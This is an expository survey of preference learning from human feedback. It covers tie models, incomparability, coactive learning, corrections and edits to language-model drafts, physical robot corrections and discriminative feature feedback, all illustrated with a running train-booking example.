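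Answering some hypotheticals involves many preferences. Armstrong imagines being asked whether ten firefighters should enter the burning Notre-Dame cathedral to save a relic, with a 10 percent chance that they all die. He reaches his answer through many smaller judgements about the relic's history, the people who venerate it and the years of life the firefighters could lose. He treats the answer as a collection of partial preferences joined by reasoning, because no single model produced it.

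Armstrong's *Toy model piece #1*, which he has since marked as obsolete, turns partial preferences into numbers. The preference "the more people smile, the better" compares only worlds that are alike in every other respect. The worlds therefore form ordered chains that can't be compared with each other. Armstrong spaces the utilities in each chain evenly around zero, so a chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. A world that the preference doesn't compare with any other gets 0.

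This completes the preference by convention, since worlds in different chains now have comparable numbers. Readers of the post found odd results, such as a chain of good worlds and a chain of terrible ones both averaging zero. Armstrong replied that another preference would have to supply the missing comparison, and that each partial preference is only part of the total utility.

Another reader added two near-copies of the worst world to the chain of three. The chain now runs from −4 to 4, so its best world ranks above the best world in the chain of four. Armstrong answered that such trivial differences belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. That seems right, but somebody then has to choose the weights, which means making the hard comparisons after all.

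### Learning from "about equal"

Suppose the first traveller may answer "about equal", and the machine knows that she does so when the gap is below 0.05. The gap between A and B is 0.6 times the difference between her weights on cheapness and speed, minus 0.1. "About equal" therefore means that her weight on cheapness exceeds her weight on speed by between 1/12 and 1/4, which leaves a strip covering about 14 percent of the triangle. "A clearly" would leave 28 percent and "B clearly" 58 percent. If we weight each answer by its probability, the question leaves an average of 43 percent, compared with 55 percent when she has to choose.

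The tie is also more useful than a plain "A over B" for deciding which journey to book. C is the best journey in 94 percent of the strip, because a traveller torn between the cheap train and the fast one usually does best with the compromise. After "A over B", C is best in only 54 percent of what remains, and A is best in the other 46 percent. If the machine then asks the traveller who reported a tie which way she leans, the answer "slightly towards A" cuts the 14 percent to the 7 percent found earlier.

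Real ties don't start at an exact gap, so a learner needs a response model with three answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of the 1960s and 1970s. In Rao and Kupper's, a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold α:

P(A over B) = σ(β·gap − α)

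P(B over A) = σ(−β·gap − α)

The gap is u(A) − u(B), and a tie takes the remaining probability. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two clear answers. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good options tie half the time, which fixes α at about 1.1. With β = 20, as before, that is a utility gap of 0.055, close to the threshold in the example. The two models then predict these answers from the first traveller:

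| Pair and model | First option | About equal | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, Rao–Kupper | 33% | 49% | 18% |
| A or B, Davidson | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C or D, Rao–Kupper | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| C or D, Davidson | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's predict nearly the same share of ties on the close pair, but Davidson's predicts many more on the easy one. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that Davidson's model separates whether a person picks an option from which one she picks. When she picks one, her choice follows Bradley–Terry. Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both whether she picks and which option she picks.

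Under either model, a tie pulls the two estimated utilities together. A simpler approach, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes to earlier work on ranking chatbots, counts a tie as half a win for each side. This also pulls the utilities together, but it treats a hundred ties the same as fifty wins and fifty losses, so it can't distinguish someone who reliably sees no difference from someone who sees one but keeps changing her mind about which option is better.

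Many developers of language models discard ties. Chen and colleagues cite the makers of Llama 3, who remove pairs of similar responses before direct preference optimisation. To test whether ties could be useful, Chen's team generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. They also ran a summarisation task, in which an already trained model identified the ties.

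When Chen and colleagues added the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the marginally better text as the winner, performance fell in both tasks. Adding the same pairs as ties, using either of the two tie models, avoided that loss and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. This supports keeping ties, but no person declared these ties, and the researchers assumed the tie parameter instead of estimating it. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties and lists the lack of human-annotated data with ties as a limitation. These experiments don't yet show whether ties declared by people would help as much.

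It is still worth letting people answer "about equal," because this may make close questions easier while keeping much of the information they provide. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that close decisions are probably the hardest for people, but that a learner needs to observe them to recover preferences exactly. A machine that asks only easy questions therefore loses information about what people want.

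Most of that value disappears if the machine doesn't know the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, "about equal" leaves 28 percent of the triangle. With 0.2 it leaves 53 percent, more than a plain "A over B" does, and at 0.7 or above it rules out nothing. A learner can estimate the threshold from how often a person reports ties, but one answer isn't enough, and thresholds may differ between people as much as rating scales do.

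Treating incomparability as a tie causes a worse error. If the second traveller says "cannot say" and the machine records a tie, it keeps only the strip and discards both ends of the range that represents her preferences. It becomes more confident about a compromise she never expressed. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* warns of a related problem in a setting where the most common outcome is no answer. The classical tie models assume that a tie means near-equality, but silence can equally mean that the matter wasn't salient to the person. "About equal" and "cannot say" should therefore be separate answers, and a cautious machine would not change the weights after "cannot say".

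### Deciding without the complete preference

*Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) builds this separation into its questions. For each pair of outcomes, the person can say that she can't compare them, is indifferent, prefers one but can't say how strongly, or prefers one with a strength from a fixed scale. The scale only ranks strengths, so 4 is stronger than 2 but not necessarily twice as strong.

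The strength labels greatly reduce the number of questions needed. With ten outcomes, a person can compare every pair in 45 questions, but comparing the strengths of those preferences directly would take up to 4,950.

Jansen and colleagues also propose a method that infers the strength of a preference from hesitation. It assumes that a person takes longer to choose when her preference is weaker, and longest when she is indifferent. A faster version also assumes that the reciprocals of the times add up along a chain. If choosing C over A takes 2 seconds and A over B takes 3, the method assigns 1.2 seconds to C over B without asking. They call this added assumption strong, and advise against using response times where the link with strength doesn't hold. For example, if a traveller was slow because one timetable was harder to read, the method would wrongly treat her delay as a sign of a weaker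 preference.

Their more important result is about when to stop asking questions. After each answer, the machine checks whether some action has at least as much expected utility as every other action under all the utility functions that fit the answers so far. If so, it can stop. Jansen and colleagues prove that, when the answers are accurate, such an action is optimal under the person's complete preferences, no matter how many questions she left unanswered. Other actions might be equally good, so a machine that has to find all the best ones can't always stop early.

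In their example, a person chooses between two actions whose outcomes depend on which of four equally likely circumstances occurs. The person prefers the first action's outcome in the first and fourth circumstances, with strengths of 2 and 3, and the second action's outcome in the other two, with strengths of 1 and 2. The first action's advantage of 2 outweighs the second's 1, and its advantage of 3 outweighs the second's 2, so it has the higher expected utility under every utility function that fits the person's answers. This took four questions, whereas comparing all eight outcomes pair by pair would have taken 28.

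Jansen and colleagues chose those four questions by looking at where the two actions differed. When they added a third action and asked about pairs at random, it took a median of 14 questions over 100 simulated runs. Using answers from 100 simulated earlier users to order the questions reduced the median to 12. No real people took part, and the guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers.

The same reasoning applies to the second traveller's booking. C has a utility of 0.66 at every point in her range, while the utility is at most 0.625 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.58 for D. The machine can therefore book C without ranking A against B.

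If C sells out, the stopping rule fails because neither A nor B is at least as good as the other. The machine then needs a weaker standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes optimisation, which requires an option to be at least as good as every alternative, from maximisation, which requires only that no alternative be better. Maximisation permits A or B but not D, which is worse than B throughout her range.

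Maximisation can go wrong over several choices. Suppose the machine has booked B with the better seat. It may swap that for A, and later swap A for B with the ordinary seat, because she can't rank the two options in either swap. Neither swap gave her something she ranked lower than what she had, but she now has a worse seat on the same train. The first traveller would suffer the same loss if the machine treated her "about equal" as permission to swap. Broome says that people should stick to a choice they have made unless they disown it. A booking system could follow a simpler rule and refuse any journey that she ranks below one it has already given up.

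## Correcting or improving what the machine proposes

When the machine proposes journey D, the traveller can reply "no, B". A correction changes part of a proposal, as when someone rewrites one sentence of a drafted email or pushes a robot's arm away from a vase. An improvement is an option the person returns because she prefers it to the proposal, even if it isn't the best available. Many signals are both, since fixing one sentence usually makes the whole email better.

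When a person improves a machine's proposal, she compares it with an option she chose herself. That option may be one the machine would not have asked about, and she only has to act when something is wrong. But people rarely fix everything, so the machine has to decide what to infer from the parts they leave unchanged.

### Coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a machine that learns entirely from improvements. In each round it proposes the option with the highest score under its current weights. The person returns something she prefers, or the same option if she has nothing better to offer. The machine then updates its weights with a rule called the preference perceptron:

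new weights = old weights + features of her option − features of the proposal

Suppose the machine starts with the weights (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for cheapness, speed and comfort, as if the traveller cared mainly about speed. It proposes D and she answers with B. Adding B minus D, which is (0.2, 0.1, −0.4), to the weights gives (0.3, 0.7, −0.1). The last two columns are based on her true weights, which are still (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

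| Round | Machine's weights | Proposal | Her answer | Utility lost by the proposal | Share of the loss her answer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | D | B | 0.14 | 36% |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7, −0.1) | B | A | 0.09 | 22% |
| 3 | (0.8, 0, −0.2) | A | C | 0.07 | 100% |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | C | C | 0 | none to recover |

The machine ends up proposing the right journey, but its weights are strange along the way. After the first round, its weight on comfort is negative, as if she disliked comfortable trains. She chose B mainly because it was cheaper and put up with less comfort to get it, but the update treats both the lower price and the lower comfort as things she wanted.

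The final weights also contradict her answer in round 2, when she preferred A to B, because they give B a score of 0.71 and A a score of 0.65. A machine that kept the whole set of weights consistent with her answers would not have lost this information. Her three answers imply the full ranking C, A, B, D, which leaves only 5 percent of the weight triangle. But the perceptron stores only three numbers, and it still has weights to use after a mistaken answer, which could empty the consistent set.

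Taking small steps made no difference to the final weights. Each proposal after the first was the journey she had just named, so the three updates add up to C minus D. If she had answered C straight away, the machine would have reached the same weights after one round.

To prove that the method works, Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that each answer closes at least a fixed fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best option:

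u(answer) − u(proposal) ≥ α·(u(best) − u(proposal)) − ξ

The slack ξ is the amount by which an answer falls short of this standard. In the example α can be as high as 0.22, the smallest share in the table, with no slack at all. The machine doesn't need to know α. If its weights start at zero, its average regret over T rounds is at most

(average slack) / α + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

Here ‖w\*‖ is the length of her true weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and R is the maximum length of any option's feature vector.

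The proof compares two quantities, the first of which is the length of the machine's weight vector. Each update adds a vector no longer than 2R, whose inner product with the current weights is never positive because the proposal had the highest score under those weights. The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² per round, and after T rounds the length is at most 2R√T.

The other quantity is the dot product of the machine's weights and her true weights. Each update raises it by exactly the utility she gained with her answer, so after T rounds it equals her total gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is at most 2R√T‖w\*‖. Without slack, each gain is at least α times that round's regret, so dividing this limit on her total gain by α and T gives the bound.

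Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound on regret. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even if the person always returns the best option, because every round might depend on a feature that has never mattered before. But the bound can be very loose. For the four journeys and α = 0.22, it is about 6.9/√T. No journey is more than 0.14 worse than the best one, so the bound isn't informative until about round 2,400, whereas the run above needed three corrections.

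Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real clicks improve a ranking, using data from 16 students who each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list and used relevance judgements from five assessors to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. Clicks therefore usually produce an improvement, but the proof also requires the improvement to be a fixed share of the largest one possible, which the comparison didn't test.

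In their simulations on web search, the perceptron had lower regret for most of the run than a standard ranking method that they retrained repeatedly. It took 30 minutes of computing, compared with 20 hours for the ranking method. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) later showed that the perceptron also fits a general scheme for learning from corrections to robots, with the same worst-case rate.

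### Correcting part of a large structure

Some proposals, such as a family tree of many species, are too large for anyone to inspect. *Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) analyses the protocol from Dasgupta's six-animal example. The machine picks the six animals at random and shows a biologist how its current tree groups them. The biologist either accepts this snapshot or fixes one piece of it, for example by saying that some group should contain the dolphin and the whale but not the zebra.

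A piece here is a statement about three species, and six species contain 20 triplets. Asking about one triplet at a time would be simpler for the machine, but a larger snapshot gives the biologist more context and lets her choose an error she is sure about, which may make her answers more reliable.

This freedom violates the usual assumption in machine learning theory that the examples are an independent random sample. If the current tree gets any triplets wrong, the biologist comments only on those, so her feedback depends on what the machine has learned. When several triplets are wrong, she picks one for reasons the machine can't observe.

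Dasgupta and Luby prove that learning still succeeds, however she picks. Let c be the number of pieces in a snapshot and |H| the number of possible hypotheses, here trees. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine finds a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of snapshots within a number of rounds proportional to

(c/ε) · log(|H|/δ)

The proof works because the expert can correct each triplet only once. Every later tree includes the correction, so even an unhelpful expert eventually runs out of unhelpful corrections.

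The theorem's bound on the number of rounds grows much more slowly than the number of triplets, but it can exceed that number when there are fewer species. For 100 species in a tree that always branches in two, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 340,000 rounds. There are only 161,700 triplets, so the biologist could specify all of them with less work. For 1,000 species, the bound is about 5.3 million rounds, compared with 166 million triplets. Dasgupta and Luby also show that the dependence on c/ε is unavoidable in some problems.

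The choice of correction affects how quickly the machine learns, and the most natural choice can be the slowest. Suppose ten trains have comfort scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The traveller would accept them all, but the machine initially predicts that she would reject them all. It assumes only that if she accepts one train, she also accepts any more comfortable one. Its most glaring mistake is rejecting the train with perfect comfort, but correcting that gives it no information about the others. If she always corrects the most glaring mistake, she needs ten rounds. She needs only one if she starts by accepting the 0.1 train, because all the others are more comfortable.

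Dasgupta and Luby's machine chooses its snapshots at random, whereas methods such as structural query-by-committee choose them to be informative.

### Corrections that point towards the target

In an equivalence query, the machine shows the person a whole hypothesis, and she either accepts it or points out an error. Angluin introduced the idea in 1988 for a learner that has to identify a concept exactly. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) extends it to rankings, clusterings and other structures, and allows for wrong answers.

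They represent every possible hypothesis as a point on a map. A road leads from each hypothesis to every other one that the person might suggest in its place, and the designer gives each road a length. The only requirement is that every correct suggestion lies on a shortest route from the proposal to the target. The person doesn't need to know about the map.

The map for ranking the four journeys has 24 points, one for each possible ranking. Roads of equal length connect rankings that differ by a swap of two neighbours, so the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The target is C, A, B, D. If the machine proposes A, B, C, D, two pairs are in the wrong order. When the traveller says that C should come before B, she corrects one of them, so her suggestion is on a shortest route to the target. It also rules out the 12 rankings that put B before C.

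The machine could make each swap as she suggests it and show her the result. With 20 journeys, this could take 190 rounds. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe instead have it propose the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the remaining candidates. Each correction then rules out at least half of them. If a correction left more than half, the ranking one step in that direction would be closer to most candidates and have a smaller total distance, so the machine would have proposed that ranking instead. With N candidates, the machine needs at most log₂ N rounds, which means 4 for four journeys and 61 for twenty.

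If each answer is correct only with probability p, the machine can't discard anything for certain. It gives every hypothesis a weight, and multiplies the weight by p if the hypothesis agrees with the answer and by 1 − p if it doesn't. When p is above one half, the number of queries is then about

log₂ N / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

plus some smaller terms. For twenty journeys, this main term is 115 queries if she is right 90 percent of the time and about 320 if she is right 75 percent of the time. The wrong answers can be as misleading as possible. However, the method assumes a known error rate, and near the end it shows the same proposal several times to check it. This doesn't help if she makes the same mistake each time.

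The condition on the map also excludes some ordinary behaviour. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that no suitable map exists if people may swap any two items in a ranking, not only neighbours. There is also no suitable map of the four journeys if, when the machine proposes D, a traveller whose favourite is C might answer B, as ours did, and one whose favourite is B might answer C. B would have to be on the way from D to C, and C on the way from D to B, which is impossible. Coactive learning allows both answers, because it only requires each traveller's answer to be better for them than D.

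Computation is also an obstacle, because twenty journeys can be ranked in more than two quintillion ways. When the answers contain no errors, the machine can efficiently draw a random sample of the rankings that fit them, and that sample is enough. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that drawing such a sample can be intractable when there are errors.

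### Edits to text from language models

People who use a language model to write emails often edit the draft before sending it. They edit for their own benefit, so a developer gets the feedback without paying anyone to compare drafts. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) built an early system that learns from these edits. Their method, CIPHER, prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain each edit, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores these descriptions and adds them to the instructions for the next draft when a similar task comes up.

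Over 200 rounds, CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails, compared with a model that learned nothing. The editor in these tests was GPT-4, which followed a hidden list of preferences. Gao and colleagues also had three people edit some of the summaries, again following listed preferences rather than their own. These editors left 60 percent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77 percent when the model had the correct list.

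Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, raise several objections to this set-up. The draft influences what the editor writes, so the final text is partly the machine's. A draft she leaves unedited might satisfy all her preferences or only two thirds of them. The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how accurately the machine has inferred her preferences. In Gao's test environment, the correlation between the two was only −0.43. They propose learning from texts the person wrote without a machine's draft, and their method outperformed CIPHER by 33 percent, again with a simulated user. This avoids the draft's influence, but it requires texts she has written from scratch, which is the work a drafting assistant is supposed to save her.

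A machine can learn from a person's edits by imitating the edited text, by treating it as the winner of a comparison with the draft, or by using the amount of editing as a penalty. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse all three methods in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They prove that imitation leaves an error that depends on how far the edits fall short of the ideal text. Their guarantee for comparisons doesn't depend on that shortfall, but it assumes that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how good the two texts are.

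They tested imitation and comparison, but not the penalty method, with two simulated editors. A thorough editor fixes everything that conflicts with her preferences, while a partial editor applies only some of her preferences, chosen at random each time. The table shows how much a thorough editor had to edit after training, as a fraction of the draft's length.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
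|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating partial edits of summaries was almost useless, as the theory predicts. The evidence that learning from comparisons works better is weaker. It did better on emails, but on summaries the results for imitation varied a lot between runs, and the two methods did about equally well when Misra and colleagues repeated the test with a different simulated editor. On summaries, combining the two methods worked far better than using either alone. The last method in the table keeps several trained models and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was close to the best method in every column, so it is a reasonable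 choice when a developer doesn't know how thoroughly users will edit.

### When people fix only the easiest fault

Misra's partial editor fixes faults at random, so over thousands of drafts every kind of fault gets fixed sometimes. Someone who always fixes the easiest fault is harder to learn from. Suppose the traveller can sort the timetable by price with one click but has to open each journey to find out how comfortable it is. The machine proposes D, and she switches to the cheaper B. It proposes B, and she switches to the still cheaper A. It then proposes A, the cheapest, and she accepts it without checking how comfortable it is.

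Both of her changes were improvements. But the machine now has the weights (0.8, 0, −0.2) and will book A on every future trip, each time losing 0.07 compared with C. In the coactive model, her acceptance of A has a slack of 0.07α. Dividing by α gives 0.07, and the bound on average regret never falls below this, however long she uses the system.

In this case, we can therefore still assume that an edit is an improvement, but not that it closes a fixed share of the gap. The damage comes from her stopping while faults remain. Dasgupta and Luby's result holds even if she fixes the easy faults first, as long as she keeps correcting until nothing in the snapshot is wrong. If she accepts a snapshot that still contains a difficult fault, their machine records the fault as correct and may discard the true hypothesis. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's method can recover from an occasional false acceptance,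 but not from one that she repeats every time.

A cautious designer would have the machine treat the change as a comparison between the two versions and learn little or nothing from the parts the person left alone. The preference perceptron already does this, because its weights stay the same when the person returns the proposal unchanged. But it never discovers C. To do that, the machine would sometimes have to show her C next to A and ask which she prefers.

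### Physical corrections of robots

Experiments with robots provide better evidence of when people step in, because real people make the corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 participants supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could grab and guide the arm whenever they chose. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of the 64 trials for half the participants and 25 percent for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them more money.

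People with the poor robot tended to withhold corrections that it needed, and people with the good robot were more prone to give unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The poor robot needed help in 48 trials, so tiredness might explain part of this. Whatever the reason, the result is a problem for any method that treats silence as approval, because a machine performs worst when it has just started learning, which is when people's silence seems least reliable. The study did support another common assumption, that people trade precision against effort, because corrections that took more physical effort were also more precise.

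Corrections can also change things by accident. Someone who pushes a robot's arm lower may also tilt the cup it is holding, just as the traveller reduced comfort when she wanted a lower price. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) compares a robot that learns from every aspect of a push with one that updates only one feature at a time. Participants preferred the second robot, and thought it was better at learning what they intended and left them less to undo. The robot still has to pick the right feature. B differs from D most on comfort, so a rule that picked the largest difference would update comfort, the one thing the traveller didn't want to change.

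Sometimes a person corrects the machine for a reason that its features don't capture. If the traveller rejects D because it stops at a station where she once lost her luggage, any change to the three weights is a mistake. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the robot estimates how well its features can explain a correction and uses this estimate to decide whether to learn from the correction.

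Two further studies show how a robot can learn more from the same corrections. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, point out that several pushes in a row are usually parts of one plan, as when a person accepts a worse position now to reach a better one later. In their experiments, people conveyed their objectives best when the robot interpreted the sequence as a whole. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, use the moment when a person intervenes. This timing helped a robot infer, from the start of a push, where the person was trying to move it, but added little to what it learned about the task's exact requirements.

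### Correcting the machine's account of her preferences

The traveller could also correct the weights directly. After the first round, the machine could tell her "you seem to prefer less comfortable trains", and she could delete the statement. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that finds dimensions that matter in a set of choices, describes each in ordinary language, and lets people edit the resulting profile of their preferences.

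One experiment used moral dilemmas with 450 participants, and another used film choices with 449. Learning with these dimensions improved predictions of choices left out of training, and including participants' edits improved them further. Unlike the studies with simulated editors, this one tested the edits against the choices of the people who made them. Striking out "less comfortable" is much easier than saying that comfort has a weight of 0.2, which fits the earlier finding that people know roughly what matters to them.

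## Naming the features behind a judgement

A correction shows the machine what the traveller wants instead, but not why. If she had answered journey D with "B, because it's cheaper", the machine could have changed the weight on cheapness and left the others alone. This is called feature feedback, in which a person judges a particular case and names the feature that decided it. It concerns that one case, unlike a rule such as "never book night trains".

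A reason can carry more information than the judgement it explains. Her preference for C over A leaves 84 percent of the weight triangle possible. C costs more than A but is faster and more comfortable, so the preference alone doesn't show which advantage mattered more. If she adds "because it's faster", meaning that speed contributed more to C's lead than comfort did, the share falls to 37 percent. A reason adds nothing if the judgement already implies it. For example, A's only advantage over B is that it's cheaper, so that must be why she prefers A.

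### Separating one case from another

Someone who files a document under "sports" might highlight the word "goalie" as a sign of that category. Dasgupta and colleagues call this predictive feedback. They study discriminative feature feedback instead, in which the person names a feature that separates two cases. For example, stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse, even though other animals also have stripes. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, suggest that people may find such a contrast easier to give reliably because it is more concrete.

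Each round of the protocol goes as follows:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The machine predicts its label and shows a past case with that label as its reason.
3. If the prediction is right, the person says nothing.
4. If it is wrong, she gives the correct label and names a feature that the new case has and the past case lacks.

In Dasgupta and colleagues' example, the machine classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher replies that it is a fish because it lives in water. Some mammals live in water too, but the feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses.

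The theory assumes that the teacher's judgements divide all cases into m groups, which the machine doesn't know, and that every case in a group has the same label. For any two groups with different labels, some feature must be present in every case in one group and absent from every case in the other. Any decision tree with m final branches meets these conditions.

Suppose the traveller accepts daytime trains only if they are cheap, and overnight trains only if they have a bed. This makes four groups of trains, two that she accepts and two that she rejects. She rejects the first train, an expensive daytime one, so the machine predicts "reject" for any train that its rules don't cover.

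| New train | Prediction and past case | Her answer | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, daytime | Reject, like the expensive daytime train | Accept, because it's cheap | New rule: accept if cheap |
| Cheap, overnight, no bed | Accept, like the cheap daytime train | Reject, because it's overnight | First rule becomes: accept if cheap and not overnight |
| Expensive, overnight, with a bed | Reject, like the expensive daytime train | Accept, because it has a bed | New rule: accept if it has a bed |
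| Expensive, overnight, no bed | Reject, like the expensive daytime train | None, as this is right | None |

After three mistakes, the machine judges every train as she would. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the algorithm never makes more than m² mistakes, which is 16 here. Each mistake adds exactly one feature to the rules, so a limit on the number of features added is also a limit on mistakes. A rule that starts from one train always covers that train's whole group, because each feature she names holds for all of a group or none of it. The machine therefore never starts a second rule for the same group, so it has at most m rules. Each feature added to an existing rule permanently excludes at least one other group, so no rule has more than m features.

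The bound doesn't depend on how many features are available, because the machine uses only the features she has named. If she names at most k different features, the bound is also at most km, which is 12 for her three features and four groups. Learning rules of the form "this and this, or that and that" from labels alone is computationally intractable in general, so the reasons reduce computation as well as mistakes.

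Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features. It made 14 mistakes before classifying them all correctly. A program played the teacher and picked a separating feature at random each time, so the run shows that the algorithm works but doesn't test whether people can do the teacher's job.

This model handles trade-offs poorly. Suppose price and speed each have ten levels, from 1 to 10, and the traveller accepts a train if the two levels add up to at least 11. If she can name only features such as "its speed is at least 7", her judgements need 19 groups. The bound is then 361 mistakes, whereas a machine that memorised her answers would make at most 100, because there are only 100 kinds of train. The theory lets her name "good value overall" as a feature, but the machine would then need some way to tell which trains are good value. This kind of feature feedback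 suits people who sort options by a few firm requirements.

### Teachers who break the protocol

People mislabel things, and some cases don't fit simple rules. Dasgupta and Sabato give the penguin and the platypus as examples of such cases. They call a case an exception if its label differs from its group's label, or if the teacher names a feature that doesn't separate the groups.

The original algorithm could treat exceptions as correct and add groups for them, but this can be very inefficient. Suppose the traveller accepts every train except one, and that one has none of the 100 amenities in the timetable. Without the exception, one group would be enough. With it, each accepted train has to differ from the rejected one by some amenity, and trains that each have a single, different amenity can't share a group. She now needs 101 groups, so this one odd judgement raises the bound to more than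 10,000 mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato also prove that no algorithm can improve on the m² growth in general.

Their own algorithm, RobustDFF, waits before it believes a reason. It counts how often the teacher names each feature against each rule, and adds the feature only when the count exceeds s, the largest number of exceptions that could share it. It also deletes rules that grow too long or attract too many stray features. With k exceptions, it makes at most

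(m + k) · ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. For the traveller's four groups and ten exceptions, all of which might involve the same feature, that is 630.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) presents a simpler method with a much better bound on mistakes. Like the original algorithm, it accepts every reason immediately, but it deletes any rule that reaches m features. A sound rule never needs more than m − 1, so a rule with m features must contain an error or have started from one. The machine creates at most m + k rules and deletes at most k of them, so it makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes, or 52 in the same example.

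Each exception can still lead to m mistakes. If every group has its own label, Sabato's randomised algorithm makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average, so the number of mistakes an exception can add no longer depends on the number of groups. This doesn't apply to the traveller, because she uses two labels for four groups.

The difference matters most over long periods. If 5 percent of trains are exceptions, the simple method's guarantee for four groups allows it to be wrong about 20 percent of the time, however long it learns. Sabato proves that another algorithm can reduce this to 5 percent, but it may take an impractical amount of computing. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can do the same.

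Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups. They define a teacher by two rules, one for labelling cases and one for choosing which feature to name for each pair of cases. For any set of possible teachers, they define the DFF dimension, d, which equals the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic algorithm can guarantee when the teacher makes no exceptions.

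In one of their examples, this number is 1. In a version with trains, the timetable has infinitely many features, and the traveller accepts a train if it has one particular feature. The machine starts with only two labelled examples, a train with none of the features, which she would reject, and a train with all of them, which she would accept. It rejects every new train and gives the train with no features as its reason. The first time it is wrong, she names the feature she cares about, and it makes no more mistakes. If she only told it whether she accepted each train, an unlucky series of trains could make it wrong in every round.

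But reasons don't bring the same protection against errors. Suppose the best algorithm for a teacher who makes no exceptions makes at most d mistakes. If the teacher makes k exceptions, a machine can run this algorithm and restart it whenever it makes more than d mistakes, since that proves there has been an exception. It then makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that hardly any improvement on this is possible for some sets of teachers, so each exception can lead to about d more mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels add only slightly more than k mistakes when k is large.

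Their proof uses teachers who reveal nothing in their first d − 1 reasons and everything in the next. If an exception gives a past case the wrong label, the machine may keep showing that case as its reason. The teacher's replies about it are then worthless, and the machine can't detect this until it has made d mistakes. This is an artificial worst case, and Sabato's bound shows that teachers who think in groups do less damage. Still, a designer who collects reasons can't assume that they make the machine more tolerant of mistakes.

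### What people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns from the features a person doesn't mention. Linguists use "pragmatic" for what a speaker implies without saying it. If someone picks a mushroom "because of its colour and shape", she implies that its weight didn't matter, so she should make the same choice if the two mushrooms swapped weights. The machine adds the swapped pair to its data as if she had judged it. It does this for every combination of unmentioned features, so two unmentioned features yield three new comparisons.

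Peng and colleagues combine this with a second kind of question. After asking which mushroom is better, the machine asks which has the better colour, the better size, and so on. It then fits a linear reward function to predict both the overall choices and the choices for each feature, weighting the two equally.

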